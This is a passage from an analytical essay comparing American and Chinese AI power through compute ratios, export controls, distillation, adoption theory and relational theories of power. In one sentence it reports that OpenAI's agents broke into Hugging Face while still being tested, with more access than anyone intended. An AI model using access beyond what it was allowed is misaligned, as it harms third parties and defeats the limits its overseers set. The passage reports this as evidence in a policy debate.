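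The ratio also falls below 9 to 1 whenever the United States spends a larger share of its compute on research than China does. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a laboratory that spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. If American companies divided the whole national stock that way, they would have 1.7 units serving customers against China's half unit, or 3.4 to 1. Larsen and Dean propose moving compute out of capabilities research, which in their example raises the share serving customers to 51% and would bring the ratio to about 9 to 1. Their percentages are illustrative, and most American compute lies outside the frontier laboratories, so the true share serving customers is probably higher. Still, the United States gets close to 17 to 1 only if it limits the compute it spends on research, as Parrack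 recommends.

### Why published ratios differ

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute over China range from 5:1 to 16:1. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank IAPS, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites a forecast of an 11:1 advantage if the United States tightens its export controls.

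| Ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | AI supercomputing capacity of the two countries | IAPS |
| 6.4 to 1 | Total compute capacity in 2025 (77% and 12% of the world's) | RAND |
| 9 to 1 | National AI compute in October 2026 | Parrack |
| 10 to 1 | Total computing power on each side | Astral Codex Ten |
| 11 to 1 | Compute available to each side if controls tighten | Anthropic |
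| 16 to 1 | Top American laboratories and Chinese laboratories | IFP, cited by ChinaTalk |

Some of these numbers count chips located in a country, and others count chips that its laboratories can use. American chips that a Chinese company rents in Southeast Asia are included in China's total only in the second kind of count. IFP's ratio accounts for such rentals, as ChinaTalk points out, but is still the highest because it compares laboratories and leaves out other companies that own chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives a ratio of 16, but it compares the two countries as a whole.

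IFP's American-to-Chinese compute ratio of 16 is hard to reconcile with Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between a leading laboratory in each country. If each country's laboratories were all the same size, both ratios could hold only if there were more than four American laboratories for every Chinese one. The two estimates probably count different chips. The choice between them matters because, with an exponent of 0.5, a ratio of 16 would make American research four times as fast as Chinese research, while a ratio of 3.5 would make it 1.9 times as fast.

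The ratio of American to Chinese computing power also depends on the date. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the American stock doubled in a year from 9 units to 18, and China started with 1 unit and added 4% as much as America did, the ratio would rise from 9 to about 13. China also obtains foreign chips, so its stock grows faster than it would from Huawei's output alone.

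### The comparison with oil

IAPS compares compute to oil in the Second World War, when Germany and Japan were short of oil and the American embargo of 1941 made Japan's shortage worse. Like oil, compute is scarce, has both industrial and military uses, comes from a few suppliers and can be withheld. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A leading Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years ago, after inflation, although each generation can do far more computation.

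Oil keeps for years in the ground, but operators replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, which limits the comparison between the two. A country that stopped buying chips and servers would lose most of its advantage in compute within that time, so its advantage depends as much on being able to keep buying as on the chips it has already installed.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the countries that host data centres to shape who controls AI and how people use it. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's output. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. *The Compute Coalition* nevertheless calls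 the American lead fragile, because it depends on how quickly companies can connect new sites to power.

Anthropic makes the broadest claim. It says compute is essential both for training the best models and for spreading their use at home and abroad, and it treats talent, data and better algorithms as irrelevant without enough compute. On this basis it asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government support for American AI exports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and each policy would weaken its competitors or help it find customers. It also concedes that China could overcome having slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster, so even on Anthropic's account compute alone does not decide the competition.

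### What cheaper training changes

In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, released the year before, with a model that cost about a tenth as much to train. If developers keep finding such savings, a large stock of compute might seem to matter less.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. Suppose a model takes nine units of compute to train, and a new method then makes training ten times as efficient. The access effect is that a developer with one unit, who could not have trained the model before, now can. The performance effect is that a developer with nine units can use the same method to train a model that would previously have taken 90. The largest investors therefore reach new capabilities first, even as older ones come to require less compute.

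Both effects follow from the same improvement, and how much each matters depends on how the model is used. A ministry that wants to check tax returns only needs a model that can do the job adequately, so cheaper training removes most of the leader's advantage. If two sides are looking for flaws in each other's software, the side with the stronger model may still benefit from it after the older model has become cheap.

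The performance effect also requires that more compute continue to produce better models. IAPS notes that this has held for over a decade, across several orders of magnitude of compute, and that nobody knows whether it will continue. If it stopped, the largest investors could reach few new capabilities, and the others would catch up.

Some people think a shortage of chips can even help. John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution in 2025 that American export controls had driven Chinese companies to invent efficient training methods, and that China would one day have both these methods and its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell the chips they had. This answers the claim that less compute is better, but scarcity could still direct effort towards efficiency, as Villasenor argues.

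Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports findings by a University of Chicago team that reviewed the literature and ran small experiments. The team found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances in algorithms, and could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. If so, a country with few chips would make fewer of these advances, however hard it tried. American laboratories can also adopt what Chinese developers discover, including methods developed to make up for scarce compute.

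### Export controls

The American advantage in compute depends partly on law. The United States restricts sales of its most capable chips to China, and it and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make them. If China could buy freely, its companies would own more chips than they do.

The export controls have had large gaps. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. The law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

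The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting compute to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres in the region then had spare capacity, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed its releases. One would expect both if the rules worked. But the evidence is thin, because it concerns one developer and American companies were making distillation harder at about the same time, which could also explain the delay. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced that it would further restrict China's access to chips.

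Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets Chinese developers get around part of their compute shortage. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving a score. A developer who distills the resulting model can skip much of that computation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

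A developer who has distilled a model still needs chips to run it. Distillation therefore undermines the research advantage in Parrack's argument more than the advantage in AI labour. It also reduces the labour advantage when the copy is smaller and cheaper to run than the original. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Beijing encourages distillation partly because cheap models are easier to deploy in factories. Such models keep selected skills of the original and lose others.

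*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the controls are becoming less effective because the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk to two or three months. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap is much larger, and, as Heim argued, the gap between the best models can be small even when the gap in chips is large. A fair test of the controls would compare how much compute each country can use with and without them.

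If the controls failed and China's compute tripled while America's stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 9 to 3. Parrack lists this among the objections to his own argument. It is a serious objection because a country that had slowed its research because it was relying on its compute would have given up part of its research lead just as it lost most of its compute lead. The controls could fail through smuggling, but a government might also trade chip sales away in a bargain over something else, such as rare earths.

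### Divided and pooled compute

Competing companies own the nine units in the United States, and each decides how to use its share, so nobody commands all nine. China might be able to direct its smaller stock to a single purpose.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the important question is whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one laboratory to match the best American models, not how many chips it has in total. CSIS thought China had enough to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends hold, though, a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, and China would need a far larger total to concentrate that many in one laboratory.

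Pooling compute would help China less than one would expect from the national figures, because American companies are so large. According to Hindustan Times, each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share of the world's AI compute at about a quarter. If the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute, and that is nine times China's share, then China has about 8%, and Google alone would have about three times as much as all of China. Using RAND's older figure of 12% for China, Google would have about twice as much.

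But Google uses its chips to run its own products and rents many to other companies. If Google used a third of its chips for research, and China had 8% of the world's compute and used all of it for research, China would have as much research compute as Google. China would then have no compute left to run AI workers. It would also have to take chips away from companies that are using them, and combine Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, which run on different software. Pooling chips could therefore remove the American advantage in research speed, but it would increase the American advantage in AI labour.

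### Power supply

Chips need electricity, and American companies have trouble getting enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay costs the American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of its electricity costs $441 million. Companies therefore care more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

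In the model, the usual time from approval to first operation is 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Another year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth. American companies can build in the Gulf instead, but an Iranian drone has already struck an Amazon data centre there, and a long war would drop the Emirates to sixth.

These figures measure what a delay costs an investor. The strategic harm could be much greater. If the United States and China were both doubling their compute every year and American growth stopped for one year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 9 to 4.5. The model covers ten countries but not China, so it does not estimate how fast China can build.

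According to The Cipher Brief, China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. That does not yet give it much more AI, because it lacks the chips to use the power. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that people often mistake resources for useful capabilities when they describe China's strength in AI. Spare electricity is one such resource, but it would become useful quickly if China obtained more chips, whether from Huawei or because export controls failed. China's surplus power and greater access to chips would therefore threaten the American position more in combination than separately.

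### Whether the extra AI workers have useful work

Demand for AI currently exceeds what the available chips can meet. In May 2026, a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and produce, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Customers would evidently pay for additional AI workers. However, much of the work has little to do with national advantage, and some of it is for foreign customers. An American data centre that answers questions for a German bank counts towards the nine units, even though that work is done for Germany.

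The value of additional workers also depends on the task. Nine times as many workers might process nine times as many insurance claims, but they would produce only three times as much on a task where output grows with the square root of their number. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. He finds that more agents solve more problems in a given time, but that their ability to solve harder problems rises very little as their number grows, and may stop rising. He concedes that there are few such experiments and that the returns could improve.

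James Tillman writes in Forethought's newsletter that some recent models keep getting better at a task when they spend far more compute on it than they ever spent on a single task in training. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, trained with 1,600 simulated continuations per move but continued to improve with many more. Tillman believes laboratories began to achieve this with general models only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. It should be easiest in fields where a model can check its progress, such as mathematics or hacking. In those fields, a country with more chips could solve problems that its rival could not, even if both had the same model.

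Parrack gives cyber defence as an example of what AI labour could do. If China used its whole unit of compute for attack, the United States could set four AI defenders against each attacker and still have five units left for everything else. Those defenders would protect only the systems someone had given them access to. A water company still running old software with no AI checking it would be as exposed as before, however many chips the country owned.

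## The view that advantage goes to those who adopt AI most widely

A country gains little from AI that its factories, hospitals and water companies do not use. People who put adoption first therefore care more about how many organisations have learned to work with AI than about who has the best model or the most chips. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the most detailed case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a study of three industrial revolutions.

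### Ding's theory

Ding argues that AI, like electricity and computers, is a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and deliver their full benefits only when people invent other things to go with them. They add little to national productivity in their first decades and much more once firms in many industries have changed how they work. By then, every major country knows about the invention. Ding thinks the advantage therefore comes later, and from more industries, than an older school of thought held. That school attributed the rise of great powers to their hold on a few new industries, where a country invented something and grew strong on the profits it kept while its monopoly lasted.

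A rough formula shows why wide use can beat a better invention:

national gain = share of the economy using the technology × gain where it is used

Suppose one country has AI that raises its users' productivity by 40%, but only a fifth of the economy uses it. Overall productivity rises by 8%. A rival's AI raises its users' productivity by 30%, but three-fifths of the economy uses it, so overall productivity rises by 18%. To catch up without wider adoption, the first country would need AI that raised its users' productivity by 90%.

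Ding attributes such differences in use to "skill infrastructure", the schools, professional bodies and technical standards that give many people an ordinary competence in the technology. An economy needs many such people because a few brilliant inventors can't spread the technology through all of it. If colleges teach a common curriculum, a firm that has never used the technology can hire somebody who has. Common standards let that person apply what they learned at one firm to their work at another.

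The claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. In a podcast by the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said he was not trying to fully explain why Britain became a great power. He asks how technology, if it drove that rise, would have put Britain ahead in productivity.

### How the United States overtook Britain

One of Ding's cases runs from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the most advanced new industry, chemicals, and made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. American chemists were well behind, but American manufacturers spread the use of machine tools, which cut metal accurately enough to make interchangeable parts. The method began in government arsenals. A machine that shaped rifle parts could do much the same for other products, so the method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

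The United States also trained large numbers of people to use these machines. In 1862 Congress gave the states land to fund colleges that would teach "agriculture and the mechanic arts". According to David Noble's *America by Design* (1977), the country had about half a dozen engineering schools that year and 126 by 1917, and the number of engineering graduates a year rose from 100 in 1870 to 4,300 just before the First World War. In 1864 William Sellers, a Philadelphia toolmaker, proposed a standard screw thread, which the navy and the railways adopted within a few years.

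The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output per person in the three countries, in 1990 dollars:

| | 1870 | 1913 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | 4,921 | 1.0% |
| United States | 2,445 | 5,301 | 1.8% |
| Germany | 1,839 | 3,648 | 1.6% |

The United States rose from 77% of the British level to 108%. That fits Ding's account, but Germany grew almost as fast, so specialising in the high-profile industry evidently did it little harm. America's population also more than doubled in the period, which added to its power independently of its engineers' work.

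Stephen Broadberry's *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998) raises a more serious difficulty by breaking productivity down by sector. American manufacturing workers produced about twice as much as British ones in both 1870 and 1913. Broadberry found that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and becoming more productive in services. If so, machine tools cannot explain much of the change. The idea that wide use matters could still be right, since offices, shops and railways had also adopted new methods, but the case supports it less directly than Ding suggests.

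Even by Ding's account, the overtaking took about forty years. If AI follows the same course, a seven-month lead in the best model will matter very little.

### Adoption by armed forces

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, proposed a similar theory for armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Under his "adoption-capacity theory", who benefits from a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favours countries that are already rich and strong. Newcomers do better when an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation, because they have fewer habits to unlearn.

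Navies needed both money and reorganisation to adopt aircraft carriers. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan had become the leading carrier powers by 1941, when Japan used six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor. Between the wars, the Royal Navy had to share control of its aircraft with the air force, while the American and Japanese navies controlled their own and worked out how to use carriers as a striking force.

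Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little. Newer groups such as Hamas adopted it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA could easily have afforded it, but they had long-established methods and did not adopt it.

Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than a weapon. A ministry of defence can download a good open-weight model for free, so money is a smaller barrier than it was with aircraft carriers, at least for uses that don't need the strongest model. The ministry would still have to give the model access to secret data, retrain its staff officers and decide which orders the model may draft. On Horowitz's theory, a middle power that did these things quickly could gain more than a superpower that bought the best model but didn't change its staff procedures.

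### Capability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the same reasoning to AI in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, as people turn methods into products and organisations adapt to those products. Their use of "normal" allows for large effects, since it also covers electricity and the internet.

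"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, defined as the ability to change its surroundings. This definition is broader than Dahl's because it includes power over nature as well as over people. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to tools and institutions. An AI system could likewise become far more capable without becoming more powerful, if nobody gave it money, access or authority. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on choices by people and institutions to exercise power in the real world.

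Test scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Narayanan noted in a talk that a model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. A product also has to work reliably. If a model makes mistakes in one of every ten contracts it drafts, a lawyer still has to check every contract.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their thesis to AI that improves itself. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so better technical design would not remove them. They accept that parts of the framework may eventually need revising, but think this would happen beyond the period anyone can usefully foresee.

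Narayanan and Kapoor also write that the benefits and risks of AI come from deploying it, not from developing it. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while still being tested, which counts against this claim. The agents had more access than anyone intended, so an outside limit on their power had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security is the kind of outside limit they recommend, but such limits hold only as long as people maintain them against increasingly capable systems.

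### From writing code to releasing software

Software developers have adopted AI earlier and more thoroughly than almost anyone else, so they offer the best evidence on how much capability turns into output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar one who was active in the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common, and compared what the two did next. To check their method, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI, where it should find no effect.

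Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and this human effort, which means that extra code makes up very poorly for a shortage of reviewers. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, that elasticity gives:

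output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code and H the amount of reviewing and other later work. Both start at 1.

| Code (A) | Later work (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 5.6 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.36 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Once developers write 2.8 times as much code, doubling the code again adds about 1% to output, while 10% more reviewing adds over 9%. A firm in this position would gain far more from reorganising its review process than from a better model that only writes code.

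Demirer and colleagues found that releases of new applications have risen since mid-2025 in three of four large software marketplaces, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

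The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which never appears in a marketplace and may account for much of the gain. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because AI tools let them build it in-house. However, a randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI-built software competes with commercial products, cautions that the trial tested the tools available at the time on code the developers already knew well.

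### What firms report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey survey that drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents (moving from trials to broad use), up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit was still 37%.

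A flat 37% could hide growth, because a firm whose profit effect grew from tiny to large would count the same in both years. There is some evidence against this in the survey, since the share of organisations with a significant effect worth at least 5% of profit also stayed at about 6%. But these figures are based on respondents' impressions, and profit is an imperfect measure of national gain. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers benefit while profits stay the same.

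The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader sample, including many small firms. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. McKinsey's figure for regular use is nearly nine in ten. One likely reason for the gap is that more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, and very few American firms are that large.

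Most European firms use AI, but few use it much. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a late-2025 European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms, in which 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly. The firms named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle, as Ding would expect.

Forecasts of the eventual gain differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital together, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would make output per hour nearly 20% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. The two measures are not quite the same, but if Acemoglu is right, even a country that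 adopted no AI would fall only slightly behind.

### American and Chinese adoption

China's government is seeking advantage in AI mainly through adoption. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and public services, and that they do not treat artificial general intelligence as the goal. An August 2025 plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who must meet such targets may count software that is installed but not used.

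American developers were well ahead in using AI to code at the end of 2024. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect AI-written code in contributions from about 160,000 developers in six countries. AI had written about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23 to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. China and Russia lagged, though the study did not cover Gitee, a domestic site that many Chinese programmers use. Daniotti and colleagues found gains from AI among experienced American developers but no significant gain among beginners, who used it more. Counting users can therefore overstate how much a country benefits from AI.

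Chinese use has since grown very fast. According to China's official internet statistics, 249 million people used generative AI in December 2024 and 602 million a year later, about 43% of the population. In the United States, a survey by economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that about 55% of people aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2025. The Chinese figure includes children and older people, so the real difference is probably smaller. Neither country is near the top of the world rankings. Microsoft's diffusion report for the second half of 2025, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, ranked the United States twenty-fourth, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, which makes them less reliable for China.

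China has a clearer lead in factories. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots follow fixed programmes rather than AI models, but a factory that already has robots and engineers to maintain them is better placed to add AI.

Chan also points out that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. On Ding's theory this helps the United States more than China, because Airbnb gets the productivity gain, while Alibaba gets a reputation and perhaps later customers. Ding argued in 2023 that observers overrated China's prospects, because China did much better on measures of innovation than of how widely its firms used new technology. The figures for personal use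 suggest that generative AI may be an exception, but comparable data on how firms in the two countries use it are lacking.

### AI that can do a whole job

Critics of the adoption view doubt that AI will spread like earlier technologies. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how slowly American factories adopted electricity. In 1899, about seventeen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. An old factory had one steam engine turning shafts and belts that drove every machine. The owner had to put a motor on each machine and then rearrange or rebuild the factory to get the full benefit of electricity.

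An AI system that could do a whole office job might need none of this. It could read the same e-mails, use the same software and take instructions from the same manager as the person it replaced, so firms could take it on much as they already take on new employees. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called such a system a "drop-in remote worker" and expected it to arrive before firms had finished integrating weaker models. Its economic effect could then be sudden, and people could not have foreseen it from the slow adoption of weaker models.

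If AI did the reviewing as well as the writing, H in the software formula would rise along with A, and output would go from 1.24 to 2.8 without anyone redesigning anything. The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured exists because people still do part of the work. The researchers accept that it could ease if models write code that needs less checking or take over later stages.

This would also undermine Ding's mechanism. A broad supply of trained engineers is an advantage because firms need their skills. If AI could supply those skills, a country with few engineers but many chips could do as well as one with many engineers. The number of AI workers it could run would depend mainly on its compute. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents already say the cost of running AI limits how much they use it.

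*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution on similar grounds. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if AI replaced that work too. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that organisations slow things down, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate what AI will do.

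Demirer and colleagues' results give this reply little support so far. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by 20%. If the effects multiply, those two generations of tools account for the whole 30% increase. That leaves almost no effect from the agents that work alone, which come closest to doing a complete job. But these agents are new, and people still had to approve what they produced.

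Some limits would remain even with much better agents. A hospital needs someone to be accountable for a wrong diagnosis, and a builder needs people or robots on the site. Many employees also rely on knowledge that no job description mentions, such as which supplier always delivers late. The reply is therefore strongest for work that is already done entirely on a computer and is easy to check, which includes much of AI research. A laboratory could automate its own research while most of the economy had hardly changed, and adoption by that one laboratory might be enough for those who expect a capability lead to become decisive.

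### Evidence that would separate the two views

Laboratories usually release a new model to all their business customers at about the same time. If Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms that have already reorganised their work should gain much more from it than similar firms that have not. If AI that can do whole jobs removes the need to reorganise, both groups should gain about equally, and within months. Repeating Demirer and colleagues' study with each generation of agents would be a similar test. If AI were taking over the later stages, releases and use would start to rise as fast as code. Otherwise, they would continue to lag far behind.

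National comparisons are harder to interpret. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI widely without building the leading models, so faster productivity growth there would seem to support Ding's view. But both countries are small, rich and unusual in other ways. A better comparison would be between regions of one country that share the same laws and access to models, particularly if some had trained many more people to use AI than others.

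The speed of any change would also test Ding's view, because he expects general-purpose technologies to take decades to alter the balance between countries. If one country's productivity growth rose several percentage points above its rivals' within two or three years of the first AI that could do whole jobs, he would be wrong about the timing, even if that country had adopted AI most widely. Statistical agencies could look for an earlier sign by asking firms how much of their work AI completes without anyone checking it, which none of the surveys above measures.

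## The view that power depends on the relationship and the context

A country could have the best models, the most chips and the widest use of AI, and still fail to get what it wants from another government. Strong states have often failed in this way, a puzzle that Baldwin called the "paradox of unrealized power" and tried to explain in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). The United States could not defeat the guerrillas in Vietnam, and Arab governments defied it with the oil embargo of 1973. Israel had much more influence on American foreign policy than its size would suggest.

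### Two explanations for the failures of strong states

One explanation is that a strong state converts its resources badly. For example, its leaders don't know how to use their tanks, or lack the will to use their bombs.

The other explanation is that the analyst expected resources to work in a context they did not suit. In Baldwin's words, the player "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". The analyst who predicted a win from that hand made a mistake, even if the player made none.

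Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help a country deter a nuclear attack but be of no use for rescuing a ship at short notice, as when North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, in January 1968. In a later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin adds that such planes can be worse than useless if a crisis calls for conventional bombs and the crews have no time to change the load.

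Baldwin prefers the second explanation for two reasons. The first is that an analyst can use bad conversion to excuse any wrong prediction, which is also Guzzini's complaint about explanations of the defeat in Vietnam. Baldwin imagines an analyst who counts two-headed goats and smog among a country's strengths, then blames the leaders' lack of skill when the country loses a world war. He would rather have analysts estimate the leaders' skill and commitment in advance, along with everything else.

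His other reason is that talk of conversion draws attention to the person making a threat and away from the person receiving it. If someone threatens to beat a masochist, the threat will fail however well he delivers it. The threat never gave him any power over that person, so he had none to convert.

Governments sometimes waste their advantages, as Britain did with its early lead in aircraft carriers. Baldwin's argument allows for such cases, but it requires people to identify the weakness before the outcome is known. Ding's theory of adoption meets this requirement reasonably well, because an analyst can count a country's trained engineers before finding out whether its productivity rises.

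### What makes something a resource

Almost anything can influence somebody in some situation, so no list of power resources can be complete. Baldwin points out that a pleasant smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, while getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Uranium was not a power resource before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for it.

He therefore wants analysts to specify the context before listing resources. Whether an architect has enough building material depends on whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. Similarly, a country may have enough chips to run an existing model but not to train a new one.

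Analysts can still make general statements about power on this view, even though there are millions of combinations of actors, targets and aims. Harold and Margaret Sprout, political scientists on whose work Baldwin draws, argued that most combinations, such as a war between Canada and the United States, are too unlikely to matter. Analysts can concentrate on the few contexts that are likely and important. They can also define a context broadly, for example as deterring any nuclear-armed state from attacking.

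The same approach measures a supplier's power. Baldwin measures a country's dependence on imported oil by what it would have to give up to do without the oil, not by what it pays. He credits the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1945 that a country's influence through trade depends on how much its partner would lose if the trade stopped. By this measure, a company that sells a thousand chips to a customer with no other supplier may have more power over its customer than a company that sells a million chips to a customer with a good second supplier.

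### Why politics has no money

Baldwin argues that politics has no common measure of value or means of exchange, both of which money provides for economic resources. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange this ability for the leadership of the developing countries. Baldwin counts money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises among the more fungible political resources, but he thinks nothing in politics is nearly as fungible as money is in a market.

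Without a common measure, a country's total power depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each context. Suppose two countries can raise the chance of getting their way by the following amounts, in percentage points (the figures are invented):

| Context | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring an attack | 80 | 50 |
| Winning a trade concession | 10 | 35 |
| Getting its candidate elected to head an international body | 5 | 30 |
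| Average with equal weights | 32 | 38 |
| Average if deterrence counts for 70% and the others for 15% each | 58 | 45 |

Country B is more powerful by the first average and country A by the second. Politics has no market prices to settle how much each item is worth, so the analyst has to choose the weights and defend them.

Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, hid such choices in a formula that Baldwin criticises:

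perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for national will. Cline gave the United States a total of 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. He scored strategic purpose at 0.3 for the United States and 0.8 for the Soviet Union, because he gave high scores to countries with clear plans for expansion. If the American score for will was, say, 0.5, then raising its score for strategic purpose to the Soviet level would have raised its total from 35 to about 57 with no change in C, E or M.

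Baldwin's main objection is that Cline measured territory and armies without first asking what anyone meant to do with them. An index of AI power that adds up chips, models and users has the same problem if its author does not say which outcomes these resources are supposed to produce.

### When a resource becomes a liability

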